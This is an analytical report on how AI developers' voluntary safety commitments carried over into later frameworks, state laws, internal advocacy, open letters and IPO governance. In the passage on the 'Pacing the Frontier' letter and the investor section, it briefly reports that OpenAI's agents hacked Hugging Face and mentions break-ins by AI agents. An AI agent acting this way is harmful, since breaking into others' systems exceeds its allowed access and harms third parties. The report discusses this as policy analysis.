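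Weak and strong promises add equally to the counts. Nvidia gets credit for mentioning "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", and G42 gets the same credit for a policy that says further development "must be paused" if the company cannot reach the required level of security.

The same list allows a rough test of whether routines carried over from the White House commitments. Of the nine companies that wrote policies later, five had signed those commitments (Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia) and four had not (G42, Magic, Naver and xAI). The signers' policies contain 7.0 of the nine elements on average, and the non-signers' contain 6.8. If signing in 2023 had left companies with useful routines, the gap should have been larger. Cohere, which signed, has four elements, and G42, which did not, has all nine. With nine companies, the test could easily miss a modest effect, but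 a large one should have shown up.

### Capability thresholds from Seoul to state law

The Seoul commitments required thresholds for severe risk in 2024, and most of the stricter texts since then still include them. Of the twelve company policies, only those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia lack capability thresholds.

The EU Code requires a little more. Under Measure 4.1, a company's risk tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier its model has not yet reached. Without the second condition, a company could keep only thresholds that its models had passed long ago. The first condition may be harder to meet. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

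California's SB 53 then legally required large developers to describe how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" for catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York and Illinois used nearly the same words. A company that wrote thresholds for the Seoul commitments can reuse them for all of these texts, perhaps with some editing for the EU.

At Seoul, companies also promised to stop if the risks were unacceptable. Measure 4.2 of the EU Code similarly lets signatories proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but METR's comparison lists no clause in California's SB 53 that matches the conditions for halting development in companies' policies. The nearest provision requires a company to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

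Three states wrote only the less demanding part of the Seoul commitments into law. Legislators, not the companies, made that choice, and they may have had their own reasons, such as the failure of an earlier, more prescriptive California bill.

### What the three state laws require

All three laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York column below is based on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the state's RAISE Act. The Illinois column is based on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

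| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety policies and audits from 2028 |
| Published safety policy | Ten topics | The same ten topics | The same ten topics |
| Report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
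| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

The ten topics include thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, security for model weights, internal governance, and risks from models that a company uses only internally. Anyone who had written a policy for the Seoul commitments would recognize most of them.

The resemblance is deliberate because legislators, at least in this case, used a voluntary routine as a template. California's legislators wrote into the law that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such policies as best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. New York's bill includes the same finding almost word for word.

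The laws do add to the routine by requiring a company to follow its own policy and to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own policy, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Illinois sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties make it riskier to write down an ambitious promise, even for a company that intends to keep it.

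#### The Illinois audit

The annual audit in Illinois is a bigger step. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes it as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work. The other two states require no independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

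The company and its auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports any material departure from the law's requirements, and assesses the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Since the law requires a company to comply with its own policy, the audit should show whether it did, but not necessarily whether the policy was any good.

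How much a company must add to meet Illinois's requirements depends on what it already does. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy promised an outside review about once a year of whether the company had followed its main procedures, and it let staff report breaches anonymously. Illinois requires both and sets more detailed rules, including monthly updates for the employee who made a report, so Anthropic has only a modest amount to add. Most of the twelve companies' policies didn't include a role for internal audit, so those companies have more to build.

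A law can also make companies willing to sign a framework when their existing routines would not be enough. In the invented example, neither firm would sign a framework with a requirement that costs 8. If a law already imposes that requirement, the requirement adds nothing to the cost of signing, and the experienced firm's cost is again 3. Something like this may have happened with the audits in the White House Accord. Illinois legislators had passed SB 315 four months earlier, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Illinois law can't be the whole explanation, because it also applies to Microsoft and Amazon if they train large enough models, and neither signed the Accord.

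More audit duties may follow. A draft federal bill would require large developers to hire government-licensed auditors, and Virginia has told its officials to study a similar scheme (DLA Piper, 2026).

The laws will probably shrink the advantage of early signatories. From 2027, a large newcomer that trains a big enough model and operates in New York must have a safety policy, even if it has never signed a voluntary framework. Later voluntary frameworks will then be about as easy for newcomers to adopt as for the companies that signed in 2023, and repeat signatures will become even harder to interpret.

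### One document for several regimes

Anthropic has given the fullest public account of how a voluntary routine became a legal requirement. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it evaluates and limits risks from cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with SB 53.

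Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says that much of the framework "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years", and traces these to the company's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic intends to use the framework for the act (SB 53) "and other regulatory requirements". It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document for practices that go beyond the law or differ from it.

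Having two documents is convenient, but it also lets a company choose which of its promises the law will enforce. In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition grew. About two months later, it openly dropped the general pledge to pause in its voluntary policy, the most demanding promise it had made. SB 53 did not prevent this, although Anthropic had claimed only that the law would stop quiet changes.

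The state laws also let developers reuse other documents. All three accept a system card, the report on capabilities and tests that many developers already publish with a new model, as long as it contains the required information. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises developers to check whether they can use their existing frameworks to comply. Illinois will also count compliance with federal rules if its officials find those rules at least as strict as its own, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

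A company with no safety policy can start from someone else's draft. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a draft for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU Code but also on SB 53 and METR's list of common elements. METR's *Published company policies* offers another draft for companies that have not reached the frontier. METR warns that these are illustrations, not recommendations, but they should still save a newcomer some work, and as more such help becomes available, it matters less which companies signed first.

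Sometimes the later framework seems to have led a developer to adopt the routine that the earlier one called for. The Future of Life Institute (2025) dates xAI's overdue policy to 20 August 2025, less than six weeks after the EU Code was published and just after the AI Act's obligations began to apply. xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, which requires such a policy. The timing suggests that xAI finished the policy more because of European law than because of its Seoul commitment.

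### The Frontier Model Forum and ISO 42001

Companies also copy routines from each other. Under its policy, Naver aims to test its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has grown sixfold. Anthropic's first policy also had a three-month interval and a sixfold margin, although the margin measured something different. Microsoft's policy has a six-month interval, as did the second version of Anthropic's. The EU Code requires companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

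The Frontier Model Forum gives its members a regular way to share safety practices. Stelling and colleagues note that the Forum published its own comparison of safety policies in 2024. Anthropic (2025) says companies have used the Forum to share safety research, document their red-team testing and explain their decisions to deploy models.

Frontier Model Forum members have more complete policies than non-members. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the three members that wrote their policies after the Seoul summit, average 8.7 of the nine elements on METR's list, while the six companies outside the Forum average 6.0. Including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would make the comparison unfair, because METR drew its list from their policies.

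The Forum may have helped its members write fuller policies, but they are also richer and closer to the frontier than most other developers, so they would probably have written longer policies anyway. A clause that several members adopted soon after working on it together there would be stronger evidence of the Forum's influence, but nobody seems to have looked for one.

Certification is a more formal way to reuse a routine. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and an outside body can certify that an organisation meets it. ISO's management standards share a common structure, so a company already certified for information security has much of what it needs, such as internal audits and regular management reviews. The three state laws require developers to describe how they incorporate international standards, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate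 would be an obvious thing to cite.

There is little public evidence that certification has led any frontier developer to accept a later framework. A certificate would also be a poor substitute for a safety policy. It shows that a company has a process for managing risk, but the standard sets no capability threshold at which the company must hold a model back.

### Do compliance staff prefer what the company already does?

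Routines could also make a company less willing to accept a better framework. The staff who run a test suite know how it works, have defended it to managers and would have to rebuild it if a new framework required a different method. They may therefore favour frameworks that the company's current practices already meet.

In the invented example, suppose the new framework covers the same ten subjects, but the experienced firm has to redo its seven routines at a cost of 2 each, 1 to dismantle the old version and 1 to build the new one. Its total cost is now 17, with 14 for those routines and 3 for the other three subjects, while the newcomer's is still 10. If signing is worth 12 to each firm, only the newcomer would sign.

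Some company statements fit this account. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. It preferred the law's disclosure rules to the technical mandates in California's previous bill. It gave a similar reason for signing the EU Code, saying that it had long championed the code's principles.

New York's law also moved towards existing practice. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the final text reduced developers' obligations after pressure from the technology industry and closely followed California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul gave a different reason, objecting in a memorandum that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier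 AI Developers*, 2026).

A company may also support a familiar rule for competitive reasons, because complying may cost it less than it costs a newcomer. Anthropic stated a different concern, that without the law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

In the same endorsement, Anthropic also asked California for more than approval of its existing practice. It said that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that regulators should be able to update the rules. Its chief executive has since proposed letting the government block unsafe models, a power that would burden developers whatever compliance routines they had.

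There is little direct evidence for either view. Anthropic has described how one of its documents developed from another, which supports the idea that companies reuse their routines, but this is one company's account of itself. The case against compliance staff is weaker still, because it rests on companies' public positions, which executives or lobbyists may have chosen without consulting the people who run the tests.

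## What influence do advocates inside the companies have?

Advocates inside the companies have shaped what the safety policies contain and helped get them carried out. There is much less evidence that they have persuaded a company to sign a joint commitment or to keep a promise that had become burdensome. In the best-documented case of an insider changing a policy, an adviser led the February 2026 revision that loosened Anthropic's policy, after arguing for the change for a year.

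### Who the advocates are and what they can do

| Advocate | Main powers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Founder or executive | Commits the company in public, approves its policy, assigns staff and computing power | Also has to bring in revenue |
| Safety researcher | Designs tests, reports results, speaks publicly, resigns | Usually has no vote on releasing a model |
| Policy staff | Negotiate joint commitments and draft the company's positions | Speak for the company, whatever they think themselves |
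| Designated safety officer | Approves or blocks decisions under the policy, reports breaches to the board | Most companies' policies don't provide for one, as Stelling and colleagues found |
| Director | Approves policy changes, can vote to dismiss the chief executive | Depends on managers for information |

The safety officer has the most specific formal powers. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive both had to approve decisions to train or release models, and the officer had to tell the board about serious breaches.

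An employee can repeatedly threaten to resign. Resigning draws attention to the employee's complaint, but afterward they can no longer make that threat and the company no longer has to listen to them.

Employees as a group can be very powerful, but they do not necessarily use that power to promote caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The board had accused him of lacking candour and did not cite a dispute over safety.

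### How employees win management's attention

Researchers who study organisations use the term "issue selling" for employees' attempts to get senior managers to attend to a concern. Employees have to compete for senior managers' time because those managers can deal with only a few of the problems brought to them. For *Moves That Matter* (2001), Jane Dutton, Susan Ashford and colleagues collected 82 accounts of managers trying to get an issue onto top management's agenda and sorted the tactics the managers used.

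The managers tied their issue to something the organisation already valued, involved colleagues, and chose when to raise it. They also used their knowledge of who had a stake in it and which arguments the organisation would accept. Their accounts are good evidence of what they did but weaker evidence of which tactics worked, because people don't always know why they succeeded or failed.

An earlier public promise should make this kind of persuasion easier. A researcher who wants stronger safeguards would normally have to show that they are worth the money, but if the company has already promised them, the researcher can ask whether it intends to keep its word. Colleagues who doubt the danger may still help because the company has said it will do the work.

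Holden Karnofsky (2026) describes something similar at Anthropic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky advised the company on its policy and reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy called for strong protection against jailbreaks by people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, which took work from many departments. Engineers had to build filters into the live product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decided whom to exempt, and made sure partner companies selling the models ran the same filters.

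Many of these people had other priorities and their own views of what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved such strong protection without something very much like the policy. He thinks the policy worked mostly because everyone knew the goal was public and had the leaders' support, so anyone who endangered the goal met "friction and potential escalation".

Anthropic also published a report explaining why it thought these safeguards were good enough. When someone later proposed changing a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to justify it in the next update.

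This is useful evidence that a promise helps advocates get a policy carried out, but it is one participant's judgement, and he is unsure whether the protection was worth all the effort. The promise of stronger safeguards for more capable models did not have the same effect. He writes that those requirements looked so far out of reach that the urgency disappeared. Staff could gamble on long shots, or improve security gradually and hope they wouldn't have to meet the requirements soon.

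### Who wrote the first policies, and what they were for

The first company safety policies were partly an outsider's idea. Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the concept and pitch it, before he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He gives three purposes for the policies. Companies would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had publicly set themselves. Legislators could later require practices that companies had already tried. And developers would come closer to agreeing on which abilities were dangerous and what to do about them.

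Karnofsky writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. Some Anthropic employees evidently described the policy differently. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold Anthropic to it. Another commenter writes that people made career decisions because of the pledge to pause. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

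These accounts are compatible, because the people who designed the policies knew about the escape clauses, while employees defending their company to a sceptic had reason to stress the firmest part of those policies. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. That impression was also useful to any employee who wanted to hold managers to the pledge.

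### An insider who argued for a looser promise

In February 2025, a month after he joined Anthropic full-time, Karnofsky began pushing for what became version 3.0. Anthropic published it a year later, and GovAI also says he led its development. He takes significant responsibility for the new version, which removed the general pledge to pause.

Apart from the company's reasons about competitors, Karnofsky's main argument is that the pledge distorted the work of the people who were supposed to benefit from it. Anthropic's policy would have required a pause or slowdown if the company had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that no model had, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. He also worried that rigid requirements took up safety staff's time, and that employees who thought a requirement was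 foolish would satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

Karnofsky wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". A pledge that could stop the company for years does badly by that measure, particularly if, as he believes, no frontier developer would slow down much on its own because of such a policy. He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable. A team that misses one will face embarrassment, annoyed leaders and a worse performance review. Employees have debated whether this pressure will work as well as the old threat of a delay, and he calls it an open question.

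The pressure he describes is a real problem, but Anthropic could have relieved it without removing the pause, by letting somebody outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky says a practical reason to move slowly on outside review is that few suitable reviewers are free of ties to the company. Many of Anthropic's employees share social circles with people at the nonprofits that might do the reviews, and could become major donors to those nonprofits.

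*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of the revision, notes that he was not at the company when it made the commitments. A commenter on LessWrong complained that hardly anyone had mentioned his financial interest, since he is married to Anthropic's president. These facts make it harder to treat him as a representative of safety staff in general, though they don't refute his argument.

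Karnofsky wanted a policy that would get more safety work done, and he thought a looser one would achieve that, so we cannot assume that an internal advocate will press for the stricter of two policies.

### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI's safety researchers could also point to a public promise. In July 2023 the company set up a "superalignment" team, led by Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

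Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on 17 May that he had disagreed with the leadership about its priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the promised 20%.

The pledge was precise, but outsiders couldn't see how OpenAI divided its computing power, so managers could turn down the team's requests without the public knowing, at least until the researchers left and said so. A public promise gives an advocate much less leverage when only insiders can tell whether the company is keeping it.

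OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments four days after Leike's post, so losing two of its most senior safety researchers evidently did not stop it from taking on a stricter framework. The commitments were easier for OpenAI to accept than for most companies because it already had a safety policy. The executives and policy staff who handled such agreements may also have influenced the decision more than the researchers did.

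Others left the same year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned in April after losing confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on whether it and the world were ready for advanced AI, left in October, and OpenAI disbanded his team too.

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of frontier developers, most of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to forbid criticism or punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Employees need such protections to hold a company to its safety policy. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

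Departures also move advocates from one company to another. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, whose founders had also come from OpenAI. If researchers worried about safety gather at one developer, it will probably keep more of its promises and sign more frameworks, even if its earlier signatures have no effect. This is one way a company can acquire the persistent traits that make carry-over so hard to detect.

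### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of several developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress until no one can understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace that work.

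The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has a copy of the list that breaks them down by employer. The shares of staff come from slightly later counts quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi). These shares are rough because the workforce sizes come from LinkedIn.

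| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Share of staff | Signed the Accord in September? | Signed the Paris Call in November? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | Yes | No |
| Meta | 62 | No figure | Yes | No |
| All others | 18 | No figure | Nvidia and xAI did, Microsoft and Amazon did not | Microsoft did, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI did not |

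Senior leaders also signed the letter, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed it as companies. Anthropic linked the letter to its own research on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to slow the pace of AI, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the American government.

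Endorsing the letter did not require either company to do anything. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. thezvi attributes the number of signatures to the careful wording, which let people support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing that it was time for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, thought the text was still "softpedaling" the danger.

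The signatories disagreed about voluntary measures, too. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wrote that the risks were too serious to leave to voluntary commitments alone and called for binding rules. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that any new tools of government would not be "expansive or excessive".

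#### Whether the letter led to later undertakings

Amodei signed the letter, and six and a half weeks later he used its central phrase in the title of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators. The essay also took up the letter's call for international coordination.

But Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei gave two reasons for writing the essay: AI's faster progress since the middle of the year and the attack on Hugging Face. He may have held the same view throughout, in which case his employees' signatures did not lead him to sign the letter or write the essay. Altman also linked the need to pace AI to the attack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he called it the first security breach he had felt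 "viscerally".

Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, signed the letter and then announced on 8 September that he was leaving, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that his posts drew responses from other researchers and from lawmakers in both parties. Amodei's essay appeared four days later and did not mention him. The public reaction may have affected when Amodei published the essay, but it is long and includes a detailed plan for evaluators, so he probably began it before Coxon resigned. Coxon thought that the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American developers more feasible.

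The letter's link to the Accord is even weaker. The Accord's terms do not slow development, and the letter plays no role in any public account of how Zuckerberg and Huang prepared it. The table also doesn't suggest that staff support decided which companies signed. Nvidia and xAI signed the Accord with at most 18 letter signatories between them, while Google had 191 and has not signed the Paris Call. Anthropic and OpenAI had the most staff support and signed both, but they had signed nearly everything before the letter existed.

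A letter that asks a company to give something up is a harder test of employees' influence. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the American military to loosen limits on the use of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that both companies were negotiating at the time to take up the arrangement that Anthropic had refused. The subject was different, but the contrast fits the expectation that executives find it easier to support a request to the government than to turn down a customer.

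### Missing accounts

Most public accounts come from people who have left or who speak for the company. Former employees are freer to talk, but the ones who resigned in protest had usually lost the argument. Karnofsky wrote in his own name, but he was defending a policy he had helped write for his employer. Hardly any public accounts come from employees who lost an argument and stayed, or who quietly persuaded a manager to delay a release.

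Employees have had good reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Of the first 1,134 people to sign "Pacing the Frontier", 267 withheld their names, including many at Anthropic, even though its chief executive had signed.

Outside evaluators may eventually provide a less partial account. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they now have such access. According to Infobae, Amodei's plan lets them speak directly to employees and publish their conclusions without the company's editorial control. Anthropic may remove sensitive information but not findings that merely make it look bad. An employee who cannot persuade a manager could then tell the evaluators without resigning first.

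## How do the incentives of privately held labs differ from those of listed firms?

Listed firms have to tell investors more than privately held labs do, and more people can sue them if their safety claims are misleading. Most of them also depend less on frontier models for revenue. But ordinary shareholders have little power at Google, Meta or Anthropic, where founders hold most of the votes. Listed firms and private labs have also carried out their safety commitments about equally well.

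### Which AI developers have gone public

Until 2026, the labs whose main business was training frontier models were all privately held. Several have since listed or taken steps towards it.

| Developer | Steps towards public trading |
|---|---|
| Zhipu and MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 |
| xAI | Became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX listed in June |
| Anthropic | Filed a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, published its prospectus on 26 October and began trading on 19 November |
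| OpenAI | Filed a confidential draft in June 2026 and says it could list in 2027 |

SpaceX raised $75 billion and Anthropic $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company, which is true only if Google, SpaceX and the two Chinese developers are excluded.

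OpenAI was worth $852 billion when it announced that it had filed confidentially for an IPO, CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports. Asked in November whether the company would list in 2027, its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so, according to ПРАЙМ's *Разработчик чат-бота ChatGPT OpenAI готов провести IPO в 2027 году* (2026). A confidential filing goes only to the regulator at first, so outsiders can't yet read how OpenAI describes its safety commitments to investors.

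### Who can remove the managers

In a typical listed firm, shareholders elect the directors, who can dismiss a chief executive for giving up too much profit. This describes Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia fairly well, but not the other leading developers.

| Company | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia | Shareholders, with one vote per share |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | Shareholders, but Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes |
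| Meta | Shareholders, but Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes |
| Anthropic | A trust chooses the majority, and shareholders choose the rest |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation |

Zuckerberg controls Meta while owning only about 13% of it, because nearly all his shares have ten votes each and the shares that the public buys have one. Page and Brin control Alphabet in the same way. If either company signs a costly safety commitment, investors who object can sell their shares, but they can't replace the board unless the founders agree.

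Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the board. A separate share held by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The founders own only about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times.

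Anthropic's public shareholders have votes, but the founders can outvote them. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) therefore goes a little too far in concluding that they will have "zero voice". *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports the company's own warning that shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers.

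The Trust may be less powerful against the founders than against outside investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He also thinks the trustees look more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. If he is right, the Trust protects safety-minded managers from investors but might not restrain managers who had lost interest in safety.

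OpenAI's business has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which held about 26% of the company at the time, appoints and can dismiss the company's directors. A safety committee of the foundation can stop a model's release. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions.

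On paper, that is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests. But the foundation and the company have largely the same board members, and when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, it failed to keep him out. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) calls Anthropic's benefit status a "bigger deal" than OpenAI's foundation.

Founder control makes the founders' own beliefs more important. It let Zuckerberg refuse the EU Code without worrying about his job, and it would let Anthropic's founders delay a model over investors' objections. It also weakens the board committee that the White House Accord requires, because Zuckerberg has enough votes to remove any director who serves on Meta's committee.

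### What companies have to disclose

A privately held lab can keep its accounts and most of its contracts secret. It also decides how much to tell the public about its safety work, beyond what laws such as California's SB 53 require. A listed firm must publish its financial results regularly and describe the main risks to its business.

Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns that its models may develop faster than it can put adequate safety measures in place. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company can't guarantee it will correctly judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and that competitors may not adopt similar safety measures.

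These warnings are useful to readers but are weak evidence of how committed the company is. Investors can't easily claim a company deceived them about a risk it described at length, so its lawyers have good reason to add pages. The warnings are also written for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else.

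Anthropic promises less in its prospectus than its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised elsewhere. According to Mowshowitz, the company will accept embedded evaluators but does not intend to slow down unless the whole industry does. On the first day of trading, Amodei wrote that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as necessary to be confident they are safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes his promise not to bend to business or political pressure.

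Taken literally, Amodei's promise is stricter than Anthropic's safety policy, which requires a delay in only two situations, both of which depend on competitors. Anthropic could reconcile the two by saying it is already confident enough, because nobody has defined how much confidence is necessary.

Just before its listing, Anthropic told the financial regulator that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. This is the best evidence that disclosure rules matter, since a company about to sell shares has a strong legal reason to correct what it has told investors. A privately held lab that changed its mind about a threshold might have waited for its next scheduled risk report.

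### How investors react to voluntary commitments

*Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth* (Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn, 2011) measured how share prices moved when American firms joined two environmental programmes. Climate Leaders, which the EPA started in 2002, required firms to count their greenhouse gas emissions, set a goal for reducing them over five to ten years, and report each year. Ceres, a network of environmental groups and other organisations, asked firms to endorse ten general principles and report on their progress.

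Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn studied 117 announcements made between 1993 and 2008, after excluding 78 that coincided with other important company news. Of the 117, 74 were by firms joining Climate Leaders, 23 by firms setting a reduction goal under it, and 20 by firms joining Ceres.

The researchers used about a year of earlier prices to estimate how each firm's shares normally moved with the market. They then calculated the abnormal return, which is the actual return minus the predicted return, over the three days from the day before the announcement to the day after. The main results leave out the autumn of 2008, when the financial crisis made prices swing wildly.

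| Announcement | Number | Average abnormal return | Firms whose shares did worse than predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining Climate Leaders | 58 | −1.0% | 39 |
| Setting a reduction goal | 16 | −1.1% | 12 |
| Joining Ceres | 19 | +0.45%, not significant | 7 |

Firms that joined Climate Leaders lost an average of about $3 billion in market value. Investors apparently expected the specific commitment to cost more than it would bring in, while the general principles didn't worry them. The losses were larger at firms with high growth prospects and at firms with weaker shareholder rights.

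The result depends rather heavily on leaving out those few months of 2008. With them included, the average across all announcements is only −0.2%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero in the main test. Excluding a financial crisis is reasonable, but the effect would be more convincing if it held with those months included.

The study also compared the firms that joined Climate Leaders with up to 1,237 competitors. Firms were more likely to join if their shareholders had filed proposals about climate change. They were also more likely to join if shareholders had fewer rights, though this evidence is weaker, significant only at the 10% level. Some managers may therefore have joined because activists pushed them, and others because shareholders had little power to stop them. The finding about activists rests on few cases, since only seven of the 74 joiners in the sample had received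 a climate proposal.

#### What transfers to AI

The two programmes differ in much the same way as the Seoul commitments, with their thresholds and conditions for stopping, and the Dumfries House Principles. If investors in AI companies think like those in the study, listed firms should find general principles easier to sign than specific limits. AI developers are also high-growth firms with powerful founders, and the study found that high growth and weak shareholder rights were both associated with larger losses.

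A firm that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost while the benefit goes to the world, but an AI developer that prevents an accident with its own model also protects its own business. Investors might therefore welcome some safety commitments, especially after a summer of break-ins by AI agents.

Share prices probably can't settle the matter, because AI companies tend to sign together and other news about them appears almost every day. If a company's abnormal return over three days typically varies by 3 percentage points for unrelated reasons, the uncertainty in the average across 58 firms is about 0.4 points, which is small enough to detect a fall of 1%. For the four listed signatories of the Accord, it is 1.5 points, which is too large to detect the same fall. Even that figure assumes that their returns are independent, and they are not.

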